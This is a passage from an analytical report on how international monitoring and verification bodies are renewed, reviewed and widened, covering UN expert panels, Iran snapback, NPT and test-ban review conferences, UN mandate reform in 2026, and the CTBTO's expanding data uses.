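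Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to the report, North Korea sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 soldiers. A second report in October 2025 put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at about $2.8 billion since the start of 2024. The team can draw on its members' intelligence and publish without asking Russia or China. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

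The team has no UN mandate. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, but a government can ignore the team's questions without disregarding a Council resolution. The team also cannot add a company or a ship to the UN sanctions list, because that decision is still made by a Council committee, where Russia and China can block it. The team's eleven members are the United States and ten of its close partners, so other governments have more reason to doubt its findings than they had to doubt the panel's. Russia and North Korea call the team illegitimate.

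The panel was also easier to replace than most monitoring bodies because it never had inspectors inside North Korea. It worked from satellite images, shipping records, interviews and information from governments, all of which outsiders can collect. No group of friendly states could replace the patrols in Ukraine or Western Sahara in the same way, because the patrols needed permission to be there. In November 2022 the OSCE opened a donor-funded support programme in Ukraine that did not require consensus, but its projects did not include monitoring the front.

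In Syria, the substitute came from the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia voted against the decision, but unlike in the UN Security Council, it has no veto there.

Gaston argues that the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto, could use its own authority to preserve the most important functions of the mission in Western Sahara. The Assembly already debated the matter on 10 and 11 November, because since 2022 it has had to hold a debate after every Security Council veto.

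The UN General Assembly has created field missions before. In 1994 it set one up to verify human rights commitments in Guatemala, and it kept renewing it for ten years. But the Assembly cannot force a state to accept monitors. The first armed UN peacekeeping force, which it created in 1956 after the Suez crisis, left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent. A new mission would also need the consent of Morocco, which has just welcomed the end of another.

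### Majority and automatic renewal

Without the veto, nine votes would have been enough to renew each of the Security Council's three bodies. The final texts on Syria, North Korea and Western Sahara received 12, 13 and 11 votes respectively. In the OSCE, even a rule that let decisions pass despite one state's objection might not have saved the Ukraine mission in 2022, because Belarus would probably have sided with Russia. The OSCE used such a rule in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia without its consent.

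A majority can also end a body that is still working. The UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 members and no veto, set up a group of experts in 2017 to investigate abuses in Yemen's war. It renewed the group three times but rejected a fourth renewal in October 2021, by 21 votes to 18. This was the first resolution the council had voted down since its founding in 2006. Human rights groups blamed lobbying by Saudi Arabia, one of the parties under investigation. Blocking a renewal is harder under a majority rule than with a veto, because a government has to win over many other states, but a rich government may be able to do it.

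Majority rule also makes it easier to attach terms to a renewal. Without a veto, the American draft would have kept the Western Sahara mission, but with Morocco's plan as the only basis for talks. A majority could similarly extend a verification body's mandate and, in the same vote, direct inspectors towards the facilities of a state that opposed it. That state might then withdraw or refuse inspectors entry. A safer rule lets a majority extend the existing mandate but requires broader agreement to change it.

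Under automatic renewal, the mandate continues unless enough members object. If the existing Western Sahara mandate had run for another year unless nine members voted to end it, the 11 abstentions that defeated Russia's plain extension would have helped keep the mission open. Only the United States voted against that extension. States might have voted differently under the other rule. Abstaining on the Russian draft was a way to support the American one, and some of the 11 may not have expected the mission to close as a result.

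The number of objections needed to block renewal matters more than whether the renewal is called automatic. If one objection is enough, the rule protects a body only against absence and inattention. If two of five veto holders must object and every state takes a position, the rule gives the same result as a renewal vote that needs four of the five. In the earlier worked example, requiring two objections instead of one raised the chance of surviving ten yearly renewals from 0.22 to 0.92.

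Automatic rules also have to cover everything a body needs to function. In the WTO, a ruling on a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing judges to the WTO's appeal court requires consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the court, which still exists on paper, lost its quorum in December 2019. A verification body with an automatic mandate would have the same weakness if one state could block its budget or the choice of its chief inspector.

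### The snapback rule for Iran

The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme used the veto in an unusual way. It ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran as part of the nuclear deal, but the Western powers feared that Russia or China would later veto any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default, through a procedure that became known as snapback:

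1. A state in the deal notifies the Council that another party is seriously failing to perform its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief.
3. If it adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions apply again automatically.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in the second step, which left opponents of the sanctions with nothing to veto. One friendly power therefore could not protect Iran, as it could in a renewal vote. However, a single accuser with a veto could restore the sanctions even if the other 14 members disagreed. The option to restore them this way was to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

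The first attempt to use snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, failed in a dispute over who could start it. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected this reading or declined to act on it, and the Council's president took no further steps. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back in force. Almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

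Britain, France and Germany were still parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal when they started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months for diplomacy failed by the same vote. The earlier UN sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

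The procedure worked as written, but Iran, Russia and China did not accept the result. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and skipped its process for settling disputes. On 18 October they declared that the whole resolution had expired. The European states and the United States treated the sanctions as binding. At the end of 2025 the committee and expert panel that should have overseen them were still not at work. Snapback could restore legal obligations without a vote, but reviving the two bodies required cooperation in the Council that Russia and China would not give.

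Snapback also damaged what remained of inspections. In early September Iran had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on steps towards resuming them after the bombing of its nuclear sites. Iran said the agreement would not survive snapback, and formally ended the agreement in November after the agency's board demanded more information. Snapback is therefore better suited to restoring a penalty than to preserving a verification body, because inspectors need the cooperation of the state that has just lost the vote.

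### What renewal votes are good for

Defenders of renewal votes point out that monitors rarely work for long without consent, because they need visas, safe roads and access to sites. A vote shows members whether the governments the body depends on still accept it, and members who pay attention to abstentions can see this before a crisis. On this view, the Ukraine mission was already over when Russia refused to renew it, and an open-ended mandate would have preserved only an office, as it did for UNMOVIC. The argument is weaker for the North Korea panel, which did not need Russia's permission to read shipping records. The vote gave Russia a power over the panel's work that it would not otherwise have had.

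Short terms may also make a body easier to create. Russia voted for the Syria mechanism in 2015 knowing that it would get another vote within a year, but it abstained on the resolution creating UNMOVIC, which had no end date. The two resolutions differed in too many other ways for this to prove much, but a wary government would understandably prefer to give consent that expires.

The other defence is that a deadline makes governments pay attention. For example, the United States attached a strategic review to the 2025 renewal of the Western Sahara mission, which might have gone unexamined for years without an expiry date. But governments can also renew mandates out of habit. The UN force in Cyprus has been there since 1964, and its regular renewals have not brought a settlement any closer.

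Members benefit most from renewal votes when they agree that a body should end and use the last vote to plan its closure. In August 2025 the Security Council unanimously extended the mandate of the UN force in southern Lebanon for a final time, until 31 December 2026, and gave the force a further year to withdraw. The mission in Western Sahara, by contrast, had about a day and a half between the failed votes and the end of its mandate.

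## Review conferences and events that force a review

If the UN mission in Western Sahara had operated under a review clause instead of an expiry date, it would have survived the failed votes of October 2026. The Security Council would have had to examine the mission, and its members could have disagreed in the same way, but the old mandate would have stayed in force until they adopted a new one. Deadlock under a review clause favours states that are content with the body as it is, whereas deadlock under a sunset clause favours those that want it to end. A state that opposes any change can attend the review and keep the body as it is by rejecting every proposal.

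### What sets off a review

A calendar trigger fixes a date or a range of dates for a review. The UN General Assembly used one for the Human Rights Council, which it founded in 2006 as a body under its own authority. Some governments wanted to raise the council's status, and in 2011 the Assembly decided to return to the question after ten to fifteen years. On 6 July 2026, near the end of that period, it decided without a vote to keep the council's status unchanged, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly decides to maintain Human Rights Council as subsidiary body* (2026). The next review must take place between the Assembly's 90th and 95th sessions, which run from September 2035 to September 2041. A calendar trigger leads to a review even when nobody is keen on one, but it can also force one when there is nothing to decide.

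Members may instead have the right to request a review. As drafted, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guaranteed only one ordinary review conference, in 1975, and later ones required a request from a majority of the parties. A majority requirement prevents a minority with a serious complaint from obtaining a review, but letting any single state request one invites constant reviews.

A missed deadline can also trigger a review, as with the September 1949 date in the 1948 trade charter. This kind of trigger suits interim bodies well because it starts a review just when the founders' expectations have proved wrong.

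An outside event, such as a technical change, is the hardest trigger to write because somebody has to establish that it has happened. If that takes agreement, the state responsible for the event can dispute it. New START gave each party the right to raise any new kind of long-range nuclear weapon in the treaty's joint commission. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. American officials wanted to discuss them under this provision, but Russian officials replied that the treaty did not cover these weapons and that including them would take an amendment.

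### Article XIV of the test-ban treaty

Article XIV of the test-ban treaty requires 44 named states to ratify before the treaty can take effect, and sets out a procedure for dealing with delay. If the treaty had not taken effect three years after it opened for signature in September 1996, a majority of the states that had ratified it could ask the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, to convene a conference. The process repeats on later anniversaries until the treaty takes effect, unless a conference decides otherwise. The states that have ratified make the decisions, and other signatories may attend as observers.

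The conference examines how far states have met the ratification requirement and decides by consensus what measures "consistent with international law" could speed up ratification. It has no authority to change the requirement, and another article allows amendments only after the treaty is in force. It also cannot compel the missing states to ratify, because a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. Broader powers might not have helped much, because under the consensus rule Britain could have blocked changes to the list of 44 states that it had insisted on. Russia could have done the same from 2000 to 2023, while it counted among the ratifiers.

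Fourteen of these conferences have met, the latest in New York in September 2025. The first took place in Vienna from 6 to 8 October 1999, when 26 of the 44 listed states had ratified. Five days after it closed, the US Senate voted against ratification. Ten more listed states have ratified since then, though Russia later withdrew its ratification. Five of the ten (Bangladesh, Chile, Russia, Turkey and Ukraine) ratified before the second conference in November 2001, and the other five had done so by early 2012. No other listed state has ratified since, although the conference has met seven more times.

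The conferences probably did not cause many of these ratifications. Most of the early ones came from governments that already supported the treaty and needed time to get it through parliament. The nine states still missing have reasons that a declaration can do little to change. India and Pakistan watch each other's arsenals, and an American president would need 67 votes in the Senate. The conferences may have done more among states that are not on the list, where a visit from a foreign minister can move the treaty up a small parliament's agenda. Ratifications have risen from about 50 in October 1999 to 179, but most of the increase came from states outside the list, whose ratifications do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

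The treaty also provides for a full review of its operation, including the effect of new science and technology, but only ten years after it enters into force. The Article XIV conferences discuss how to bring the treaty into force, and the treaty does not require any conference to review whether the Vienna commission is well designed for a 30-year wait. The commission's members can raise that question at their regular meetings, but they are not obliged to answer it.

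### The 1995 bargain

A review can have much more influence when members face a choice they cannot postpone. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced such a choice in 1995, when they had to decide how long to extend the treaty. The treaty did not offer termination as an option or specify what would happen if no form of extension won a majority.

The nuclear powers and their allies wanted a permanent treaty. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of fixed terms, so that the nuclear powers would have to show progress on disarmament before each extension. Canada collected support for permanence from more than 100 of the 178 parties, which was enough to win a vote. But a narrow or bitter victory would have weakened a treaty that depends on nearly every state accepting it, so the supporters of permanence were willing to make concessions to avoid a vote.

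South Africa proposed much of the bargain under which the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent on 11 May 1995 and promised stronger reviews. Conferences would take place automatically every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before. The conferences would judge past performance and identify further steps. A separate decision set out principles and goals, including the completion of a test-ban treaty by 1996. The parties also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab governments had made a condition of accepting the permanent extension.

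States without nuclear weapons thus gave up any future date on which a majority could have demanded better terms, in exchange for a schedule of meetings and some promises. China carried out a nuclear test four days later, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both governments still signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, so the most concrete promise was kept on time. Promises that had neither a deadline nor an ongoing negotiation fared much worse.

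### Reviews that end without agreement

The parties have held six review conferences since the treaty became permanent. They agreed on a final document in 2000 and 2010 but failed in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. Of the five conferences up to 1995, two produced an agreed review of the treaty's operation. The 1995 conference agreed on extension but not on a review. Six conferences are too few to measure the effect of the reforms, but their results do not suggest that more regular and better prepared reviews made agreement easier.

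The disputes were often about commitments made at earlier reviews. In 2005 the parties spent more than half the conference on procedure and the agenda, partly because the United States resisted references to the disarmament steps it had accepted in 2000. In 2010 the parties agreed that a meeting on a Middle East zone would be held by 2012, but it never took place, and in 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a new plan for it. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text over passages on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant its forces had occupied.

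The rules allow a two-thirds vote on substance if the parties cannot reach consensus, but the parties have never used it at these conferences. A vote could not make a nuclear power disarm, and it would publicly expose the parties' divisions. Consensus among some 190 states is fragile even if almost all are flexible. If each state independently had a 0.5% chance of blocking, they would reach agreement only about 39% of the time. In reality, governments act in groups, and a few powerful ones do most of the blocking.

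None of these failures ended the treaty or its inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under separate agreements with each state, which stay in force whatever happens at a review conference. Russia's objection in 2022 only stopped the parties from adopting a final document. If the treaty had needed renewal by consensus every five years, it would have lapsed long before then.

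### A negotiating mandate that nobody withdrew

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its parties tried to add them through the review process. In 1991 a review conference asked government experts to study whether verification was technically feasible, and gave a majority of the parties the right to request a special conference on the results. The experts examined 21 possible measures. A majority then requested the special conference, which met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding agreement.

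The group began work in January 1995. By 2001 its chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages, providing for declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, investigations and a permanent organisation to run them. The negotiations stopped after the United States rejected the text, and any agreement based on it, that July. It said the text would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk.

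At the next review conference, in December 2001, the United States proposed on the last day that the parties end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other governments refused, and the conference adjourned for a year to avoid an open collapse. When it resumed, the parties agreed on a short programme of annual meetings. They have never withdrawn the mandate, but the group has not met since August 2001.

An expiry date would have removed the mandate without saving the negotiations, because the main obstacle was American opposition to the text. Supporters of verification had good reason to refuse the American proposal, since a new mandate would have needed consensus and the United States could have blocked it. A dormant group also costs nothing. But the old mandate may allow a government that dislikes a smaller practical step to insist on returning to the full treaty, knowing that others will refuse.

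The parties made another attempt in December 2022, when the ninth review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. Its subjects include compliance and verification, and it may consider legally binding measures. The conference told the group to try to finish by the end of 2025, and in any case before the tenth review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. In December 2024 its members came close to creating two mechanisms, one for following developments in science and one for international assistance, but could not reach consensus. The group also missed the 2025 target, which carried no penalty. The later date may put more pressure on the group because the parties will then have to meet and account for the result.

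### What the UN found in its own mandates

A few arms control treaties can show how reviews fail, but not how often institutions provide for them. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) offers broader evidence. The UN calls any instruction to act a mandate, so many mandates are far smaller than the founding mandate of a verification body. The main UN organs and their subsidiaries have issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. Nearly 4,000 of these count as active because current budget papers cite them, and more than 85% of the active ones have no instructions on review or termination.

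Governments still discuss mandates that lack review instructions. The General Assembly's agenda for its 78th session contained 371 regularly recurring items, including 215 that come up every year. About one in five of the annual items led to no resolution or decision in 2024. Since 2010, more than half of the resolutions the Assembly has adopted on recurring subjects have been very or extremely similar to earlier versions. The UN Secretary-General also found that members may renew a mandate by default even when it has clear review instructions. Repeated discussion is a poor substitute for a decision, although it can help governments build agreement on subjects that have no quick solution.

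In 2006 the UN began examining mandates more than five years old, one by one, but the process proved unmanageable and achieved little. A regular cycle would also be demanding, since reviewing each of the 4,000 active documents every three to five years would mean roughly 800 to 1,300 reviews a year for governments. Small delegations already struggle with the existing volume, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report back by the Co-Chairs* (2025), which summarised talks among member states on how to improve the system.

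### Resolution 80/251

The General Assembly responded by adopting resolution 80/251 on 31 March 2026. CGTN's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on mandate creation, implementation* (2026) reports 168 votes in favour and four against, from Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia. The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), commits members to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate. It encourages cycles of three to five years and calls for reviews to examine results as well as activities.

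In the resolution, the Assembly made review the general rule but left expiry as an option. The Secretary-General had proposed expiry clauses for new resolutions, but the co-chairs' United Nations report describes a split among governments. Several insisted that a mandate should remain valid until states complete or terminate it, while others wanted expiry dates from the start. The final text calls for "mandate retirement clauses" only where appropriate, and confirms that a mandate remains valid until states have fully implemented it, it expires under its own terms, or states decide to change or end it.

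Paragraph 25 exempts four kinds of mandate from the planned clear-out of existing mandates: those that create institutions, those in the UN Charter, those that set universal norms, and those concerning current political situations that affect peace and security. Members still have a duty to put review clauses in new mandates. The founding mandate of an existing UN inspectorate would probably be exempt, but if the Assembly founded a verification body now, the body's mandate should contain a review clause. The resolution has limited reach beyond the Assembly. It calls on other UN organs to follow the same approach in their own way, and bodies such as the Vienna commission and the OPCW answer to their own members.

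A working group had until the end of May 2026 to write model clauses for reviewing and retiring mandates. Its co-chairs, from Jamaica and Norway, circulated drafts on 8 May and invited written comments within a week. One draft clause required only that a review take place. Another named a session of the Assembly at which members would both review the mandate and decide whether it should continue. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) of 20 May called the first version a minimum and asked for the second to be the standard wording. It also asked for the phrase "to continue, modify, or retire the mandate" in all the clauses, and for optional benchmarks for judging results.

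The co-chairs finished on time, and the United Nations' *AHWG Templates and Model Clauses* (2026) is dated 29 May. On 2 June, one co-chair presented the documents as a tool for delegations to adapt and said that the first concept note based on the new templates had arrived that day, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026). The model clauses are available, but the Assembly does not appear to have formally adopted them, and no government has to use their wording.

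Agreement on how to apply them has been slower. By the end of August, the working group also had to develop criteria for renewing, merging or retiring mandates and a procedure for reviewing existing ones. The EU suggested asking whether an issue still needs international attention, whether the mandate produces results, whether another body already does the work, and whether the results justify the cost. The American delegate liked these questions but expected governments to disagree about what was still relevant, and thought overlap would be easier to start with because members could at least agree on which mandates resembled each other.

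Poorer countries had more to lose if mandates were cut. In late June the Group of Least Developed Countries warned, according to the United Nations transcript, that a shortage of money should lead to more funding, not to a mandate's retirement. Reviews that judge only results miss this problem, because a government can underfund a programme and later cite its poor performance. The group also objected to setting criteria before the Secretary-General had delivered all the evidence. His list of inactive, duplicative and completed mandates is not due until the end of December 2026. In mid-July members were still discussing both the criteria and the procedure. The working group itself has a fixed end date of 30 April 2027.

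### Objections to standard expiry dates

Human rights groups worried that the reform would go further and impose standard expiry dates. During the negotiations, twelve organisations argued in the *Joint NGO Submission*, published by the International Service for Human Rights, that a human rights mandate should last as long as the violations and their causes do. In a long conflict, they preferred renewal for longer periods to a timetable set without regard to how slowly conditions change.

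They also opposed requiring consensus for renewal. An investigation into a particular country is divisive because its government may be responsible for the abuses, and a consensus rule would give that government and its allies a veto. The end of the Yemen inquiry in 2021 suggests that a government can still block renewal under majority voting, but it has to persuade many others to vote with it.

Another objection is that if reviewers measure a mandate's impact by the target government's cooperation, that government can make the mandate fail by refusing entry. The groups pointed out that investigators can document abuses and preserve evidence without visiting the country. The objection also applies to weapons inspectors. A review of UNMOVIC in 2001 would have found that it had carried out no inspections, because Iraq would not admit it. Reviewers who counted only inspections would have recommended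 closing a body that proved ready to work at short notice a year later.

The ISHR submission supported review clauses in new mandates and recommended existing criteria for deciding when to create, renew or end an investigation. It argued that the body that created a mandate should review it individually, instead of a separate group judging many mandates together. That would protect specialised work from reviewers who do not understand it, but it would also leave the decision with governments and staff that may be attached to the mandate. A persisting problem is a reason to keep a body, but reviewers also have to ask whether that body is doing anything useful about it.

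### What gives a review force

The reviews with the clearest results required members to make a specific decision. In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long to extend it, and states could attach their demands to that decision. The five-yearly conferences since then have had to review how the treaty is working, which they can do for four weeks without deciding anything. The EU's preferred model clause would bring UN reviews closer to requiring a specific decision. Such a decision does not have to be difficult. Members had to decide on the Human Rights Council's status in July 2026, and they did so without a vote.

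The rules also have to state what happens if members fail to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for changes to its lists of controlled chemicals. After a state proposes a change, the head of the OPCW assesses its consequences and the executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it counts as approved unless a member objects within 90 days. If one objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type the lists did not include. The members added these agents in November 2019, the first change to the lists since the convention took effect.

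This kind of default applies to a proposal, not to the organisation's existence. A technical correction is adopted if no one objects, and the inspectors keep working whether or not it is adopted. Founders could instead provide that the body closes if its review ends without a decision, but that would be a sunset clause, with the bargaining power that gives to a veto holder.

Members also need evidence from people with no stake in the answer. The UN's recent study of its own reports shows the difficulty. Secretariat staff reviewed more than 600 series of reports, with contributions from over 20 UN entities, and found that most were fine as they were. According to the United Nations transcript of the working group's meeting on 16 July, they saw a chance to combine content in fewer than 5% of cases and to change the frequency or format in about 10%. They may well have been right, but they were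 judging the UN system's own work. The EU asked for the method and a list of the reports concerned. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, called the result a slow start.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its parties to assess at least every four years whether the limits are adequate. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits for all parties. The original protocol required parties only to halve the main ozone-damaging gases by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

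| Review | Question before the members | If they do not reach consensus | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XIV conferences | How to speed up ratification | Nothing changes | Ratification records and the Vienna secretariat |
| Non-proliferation reviews since 1995 | How well the treaty is working | Treaty continues, usually without a final document | Governments and the nuclear inspectorate |
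| Chemical weapons lists | Whether to adopt a proposed change | Two thirds can approve it | Technical assessment by the OPCW |
| Montreal Protocol assessments | Whether to tighten the limits | Two thirds can tighten them | Outside expert panels |

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that a review clause cannot supply. The science became clearer, chemical companies developed substitutes, and no major power saw the gases as essential to its security. Expert panels would have less influence on a government that wanted to hide a weapons programme. They could still help an interim verification body answer narrower questions, such as whether its instruments work and whether they miss a new technology. A state that rejects the panel's findings on those questions has to explain why, and the other members have a more reliable source than the secretariat's assessment of its own work.

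## Narrow mandates and how they widen

An expert panel can tell members whether a body's instruments work, but whether staff may use them for something new depends on the mandate and who gets to interpret it.

### Ways to limit a mandate

A closed list names every permitted task and rules out the rest. The INF Treaty came close by confining inspectors largely to listed sites. A closed list reassures a wary state, but it goes out of date, and changing it usually takes the agreement of the states that insisted on it.

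A list of forbidden tasks leaves staff free to do anything else that serves the body's purpose. The World Bank's founding articles, for example, bar it from interfering in members' politics and allow it to weigh only economic considerations. In the 1990s the Bank began working against corruption anyway, reasoning that corruption slows growth. Its lawyers and managers had widened their reading of "economic" without any amendment to the articles.

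A budget ceiling limits how much work a body does, but not what kind. CTBTO reports that the test-ban commission's members froze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. If prices rise by 3% a year, the commission will lose nearly 6% of its purchasing power by the end of 2027. Staff would then have to cut some work, but the ceiling does not require them to start with side work. Donors can also pay for extra work, as the European Union and Japan do for a project in which the commission measures the normal background level of radioactive xenon.

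Founders can also bar staff from judging compliance, as the test-ban treaty does. Staff then collect and analyse data, and governments decide whether anyone has broken the rules. A suspicious state can accept monitoring more easily if the monitors will never formally accuse it.

The last way to keep a mandate narrow is to require a vote before any new activity. The Vienna commission has 187 members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. If all of them vote, a new activity needs 125 supporters. But if staff start the activity first and members have to vote to stop it, 63 supporters are enough to keep it going. Requiring approval in advance is therefore a much tighter limit than letting members object later, even with the same majority.

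### The task list of 1996

The resolution that founded the Vienna commission sets out dozens of tasks, down to staff rules and draft manuals for each monitoring technology. Paragraphs 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15 introduce their lists with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so staff can add tasks that fit the subject fixed by each paragraph's opening words. Under paragraph 10, for example, they could add a task concerning the future secretariat's organisation, but not one concerning earthquakes.

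Paragraph 14 leaves more room for interpretation. It requires the commission to supervise the testing of the monitoring network and data centre and their "provisional operation as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. It does not specify what the operation must be necessary for, or who decides. It could mean that staff need only switch stations on for tests, or that they should run the network continuously because nobody can be sure that an idle network will be ready when the treaty takes effect. In practice, the commission adopted the wider reading. Paragraph 5 uses the same words for what members must pay for, so this reading also brought in funding for continuous operation.

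An appendix, labelled "indicative" and "illustrative", lists further verification tasks. It describes the list in paragraph 12 as "explicitly non-exhaustive" and adds four more items to it. The drafters evidently knew they could not foresee everything. Paragraph 7 also lets the commission make whatever agreements its functions require, a power that later proved useful when outsiders asked for data.

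The commission's work outside monitoring expanded early, from advising states on ratification to promoting it. Under paragraph 18, the commission is to follow the ratification process and give states legal and technical advice "if requested". Yet CTBTO describes promoting signature and ratification as one of the commission's two main activities. Six of the nine states whose ratification is missing have signed the treaty, so they are members of the commission and owe a share of its costs, including the cost of encouraging them to ratify.

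### Reporting on North Korea

North Korea's first announced nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, showed how much the commission could do under provisional operation. According to CTBTO (2007), signatories received an automatic estimate of the time, place and size of the event in less than two hours. Two days later, analysts issued a reviewed estimate that narrowed the location to 880 square kilometres, within the treaty's 1,000-square-kilometre limit for an on-site inspection. They used about 60% of the planned stations and had to divert resources from other work to meet the treaty's timetable.

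There was no vote before this work began. On the day of the event, the secretariat announced that it was supplying data "in accordance with its mandate" (CTBTO 2006). Signatories met in a special session on 13 October and thanked the staff for their speed, and the CTBTO summary of the meeting mentions no objection. North Korea had not signed the treaty, so it could not object at the meeting. The staff were in any case using the network for its intended purpose, only faster than usual, and they let governments decide what the event had been.

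Leaving the verdict to governments is harder when journalists want an answer. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at Lop Nur. Floyd (2026) responded to press inquiries on 6 February in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, writing that the commission's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. Within days, a Chinese ambassador was citing the statement as a refutation of the American charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

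On 17 February Floyd added that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of explosive yield that the network can reliably identify, so nobody could determine their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, but the first was much easier to cite as a finding of compliance. Governments can treat a technical description as a judgement even when the body that issued it is barred from judging compliance.

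### Tsunami warnings

The use of test-ban data for tsunami warning took nearly two years to approve. The earthquake of 26 December 2004 registered at 78 of the commission's stations. Several affected countries received the data because they had signed the treaty, but India could not receive it because it had not signed. On 4 March 2005 the members agreed to a trial in which staff would send data directly to warning centres recognised by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* describes this as the first release of current data to anyone other than signatories.

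Members raised three objections. Some read the treaty as limiting the data to governments that had signed it. Others feared that the commission would turn into a disaster-warning service before it had finished its main job. Brazil and Argentina argued that continuous data would let the United States benefit from the treaty without ratifying it. But the Senate had rejected the treaty long before the tsunami trial, and as a signatory the United States was already entitled to the data. The argument did not convince most other members. China and Israel, usually strict about confidentiality, did not oppose the trial.

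The Arms Control Association reports that the decision barred any contribution that would "divert or change" the commission's task. But in the text published by CTBTO (2005), those words appear only in the preamble, as views that members had expressed in a working group. The operative part told the secretariat, whose own work might grow as a result, to test the data's usefulness and to examine the legal basis, the costs and the confidentiality problem.

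The trial went well, and in November 2006 the members endorsed a permanent service (CTBTO, 2006) but kept some limits on it. Under CTBTO's *Model Tsunami Warning Agreement* (2007), only organisations on a UNESCO list may receive the data. The secretariat had put the minimum cost of the service at $250,000 a year, about a quarter of one per cent of its 2005 budget. The commission had ten tsunami warning agreements by the end of 2011 and 22 by the end of 2025.

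### Radiation from Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. A station about 200 kilometres away picked up radioactive particles the next day. Signatories received the readings daily, but the commission could not publish them because its members had never agreed that it should monitor nuclear accidents. A Swedish scientist who had worked at the commission told Butler that certain member states wanted all the data kept secret (*Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*). Austria published summaries because it considered itself free to use the data it received.

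Approval came more quickly and less formally than it had for tsunamis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization asked for data on 17 March, according to CTBTO. During the secretariat's briefings, signatories recommended closer cooperation with the IAEA, and that cooperation began on 21 March, according to CTBTO's *2011 Annual Report* (2022). The report does not mention a vote or a formal objection. The improvised arrangement became a standing role the following year, when the commission joined the committee through which international organisations coordinate their response to nuclear emergencies.

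Russia, a member, objected openly after a later accident. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation. Analysts suspected that a nuclear-powered missile had failed. By 13 August five of Russia's seven radionuclide stations had stopped transmitting, although two resumed within a week. Russian officials blamed communication problems (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). But Russia's deputy foreign minister also accused the commission of meddling by sharing information with the public. He argued that sending data was voluntary and that the commission's mandate did not cover weapons development.

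He had a point about the mandate, since a failed missile engine is not a nuclear test explosion. But the same detectors pick up both, so staff cannot avoid collecting the evidence. Russia could not undo the commission's wider role by itself, but it could switch off the stations on its territory, which would also weaken the monitoring of nuclear tests.

### UNSCOM and the spying claims

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a fairly narrow mandate. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and few employees of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

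Iraq hid weapons and documents, so from the mid-1990s UNSCOM also investigated how it hid them. Its inspectors began to listen to Iraqi radio traffic, with equipment and help from governments. These methods served the mandate, but the security units that Iraq used to conceal weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who learned how the concealment worked also learned how to find him.

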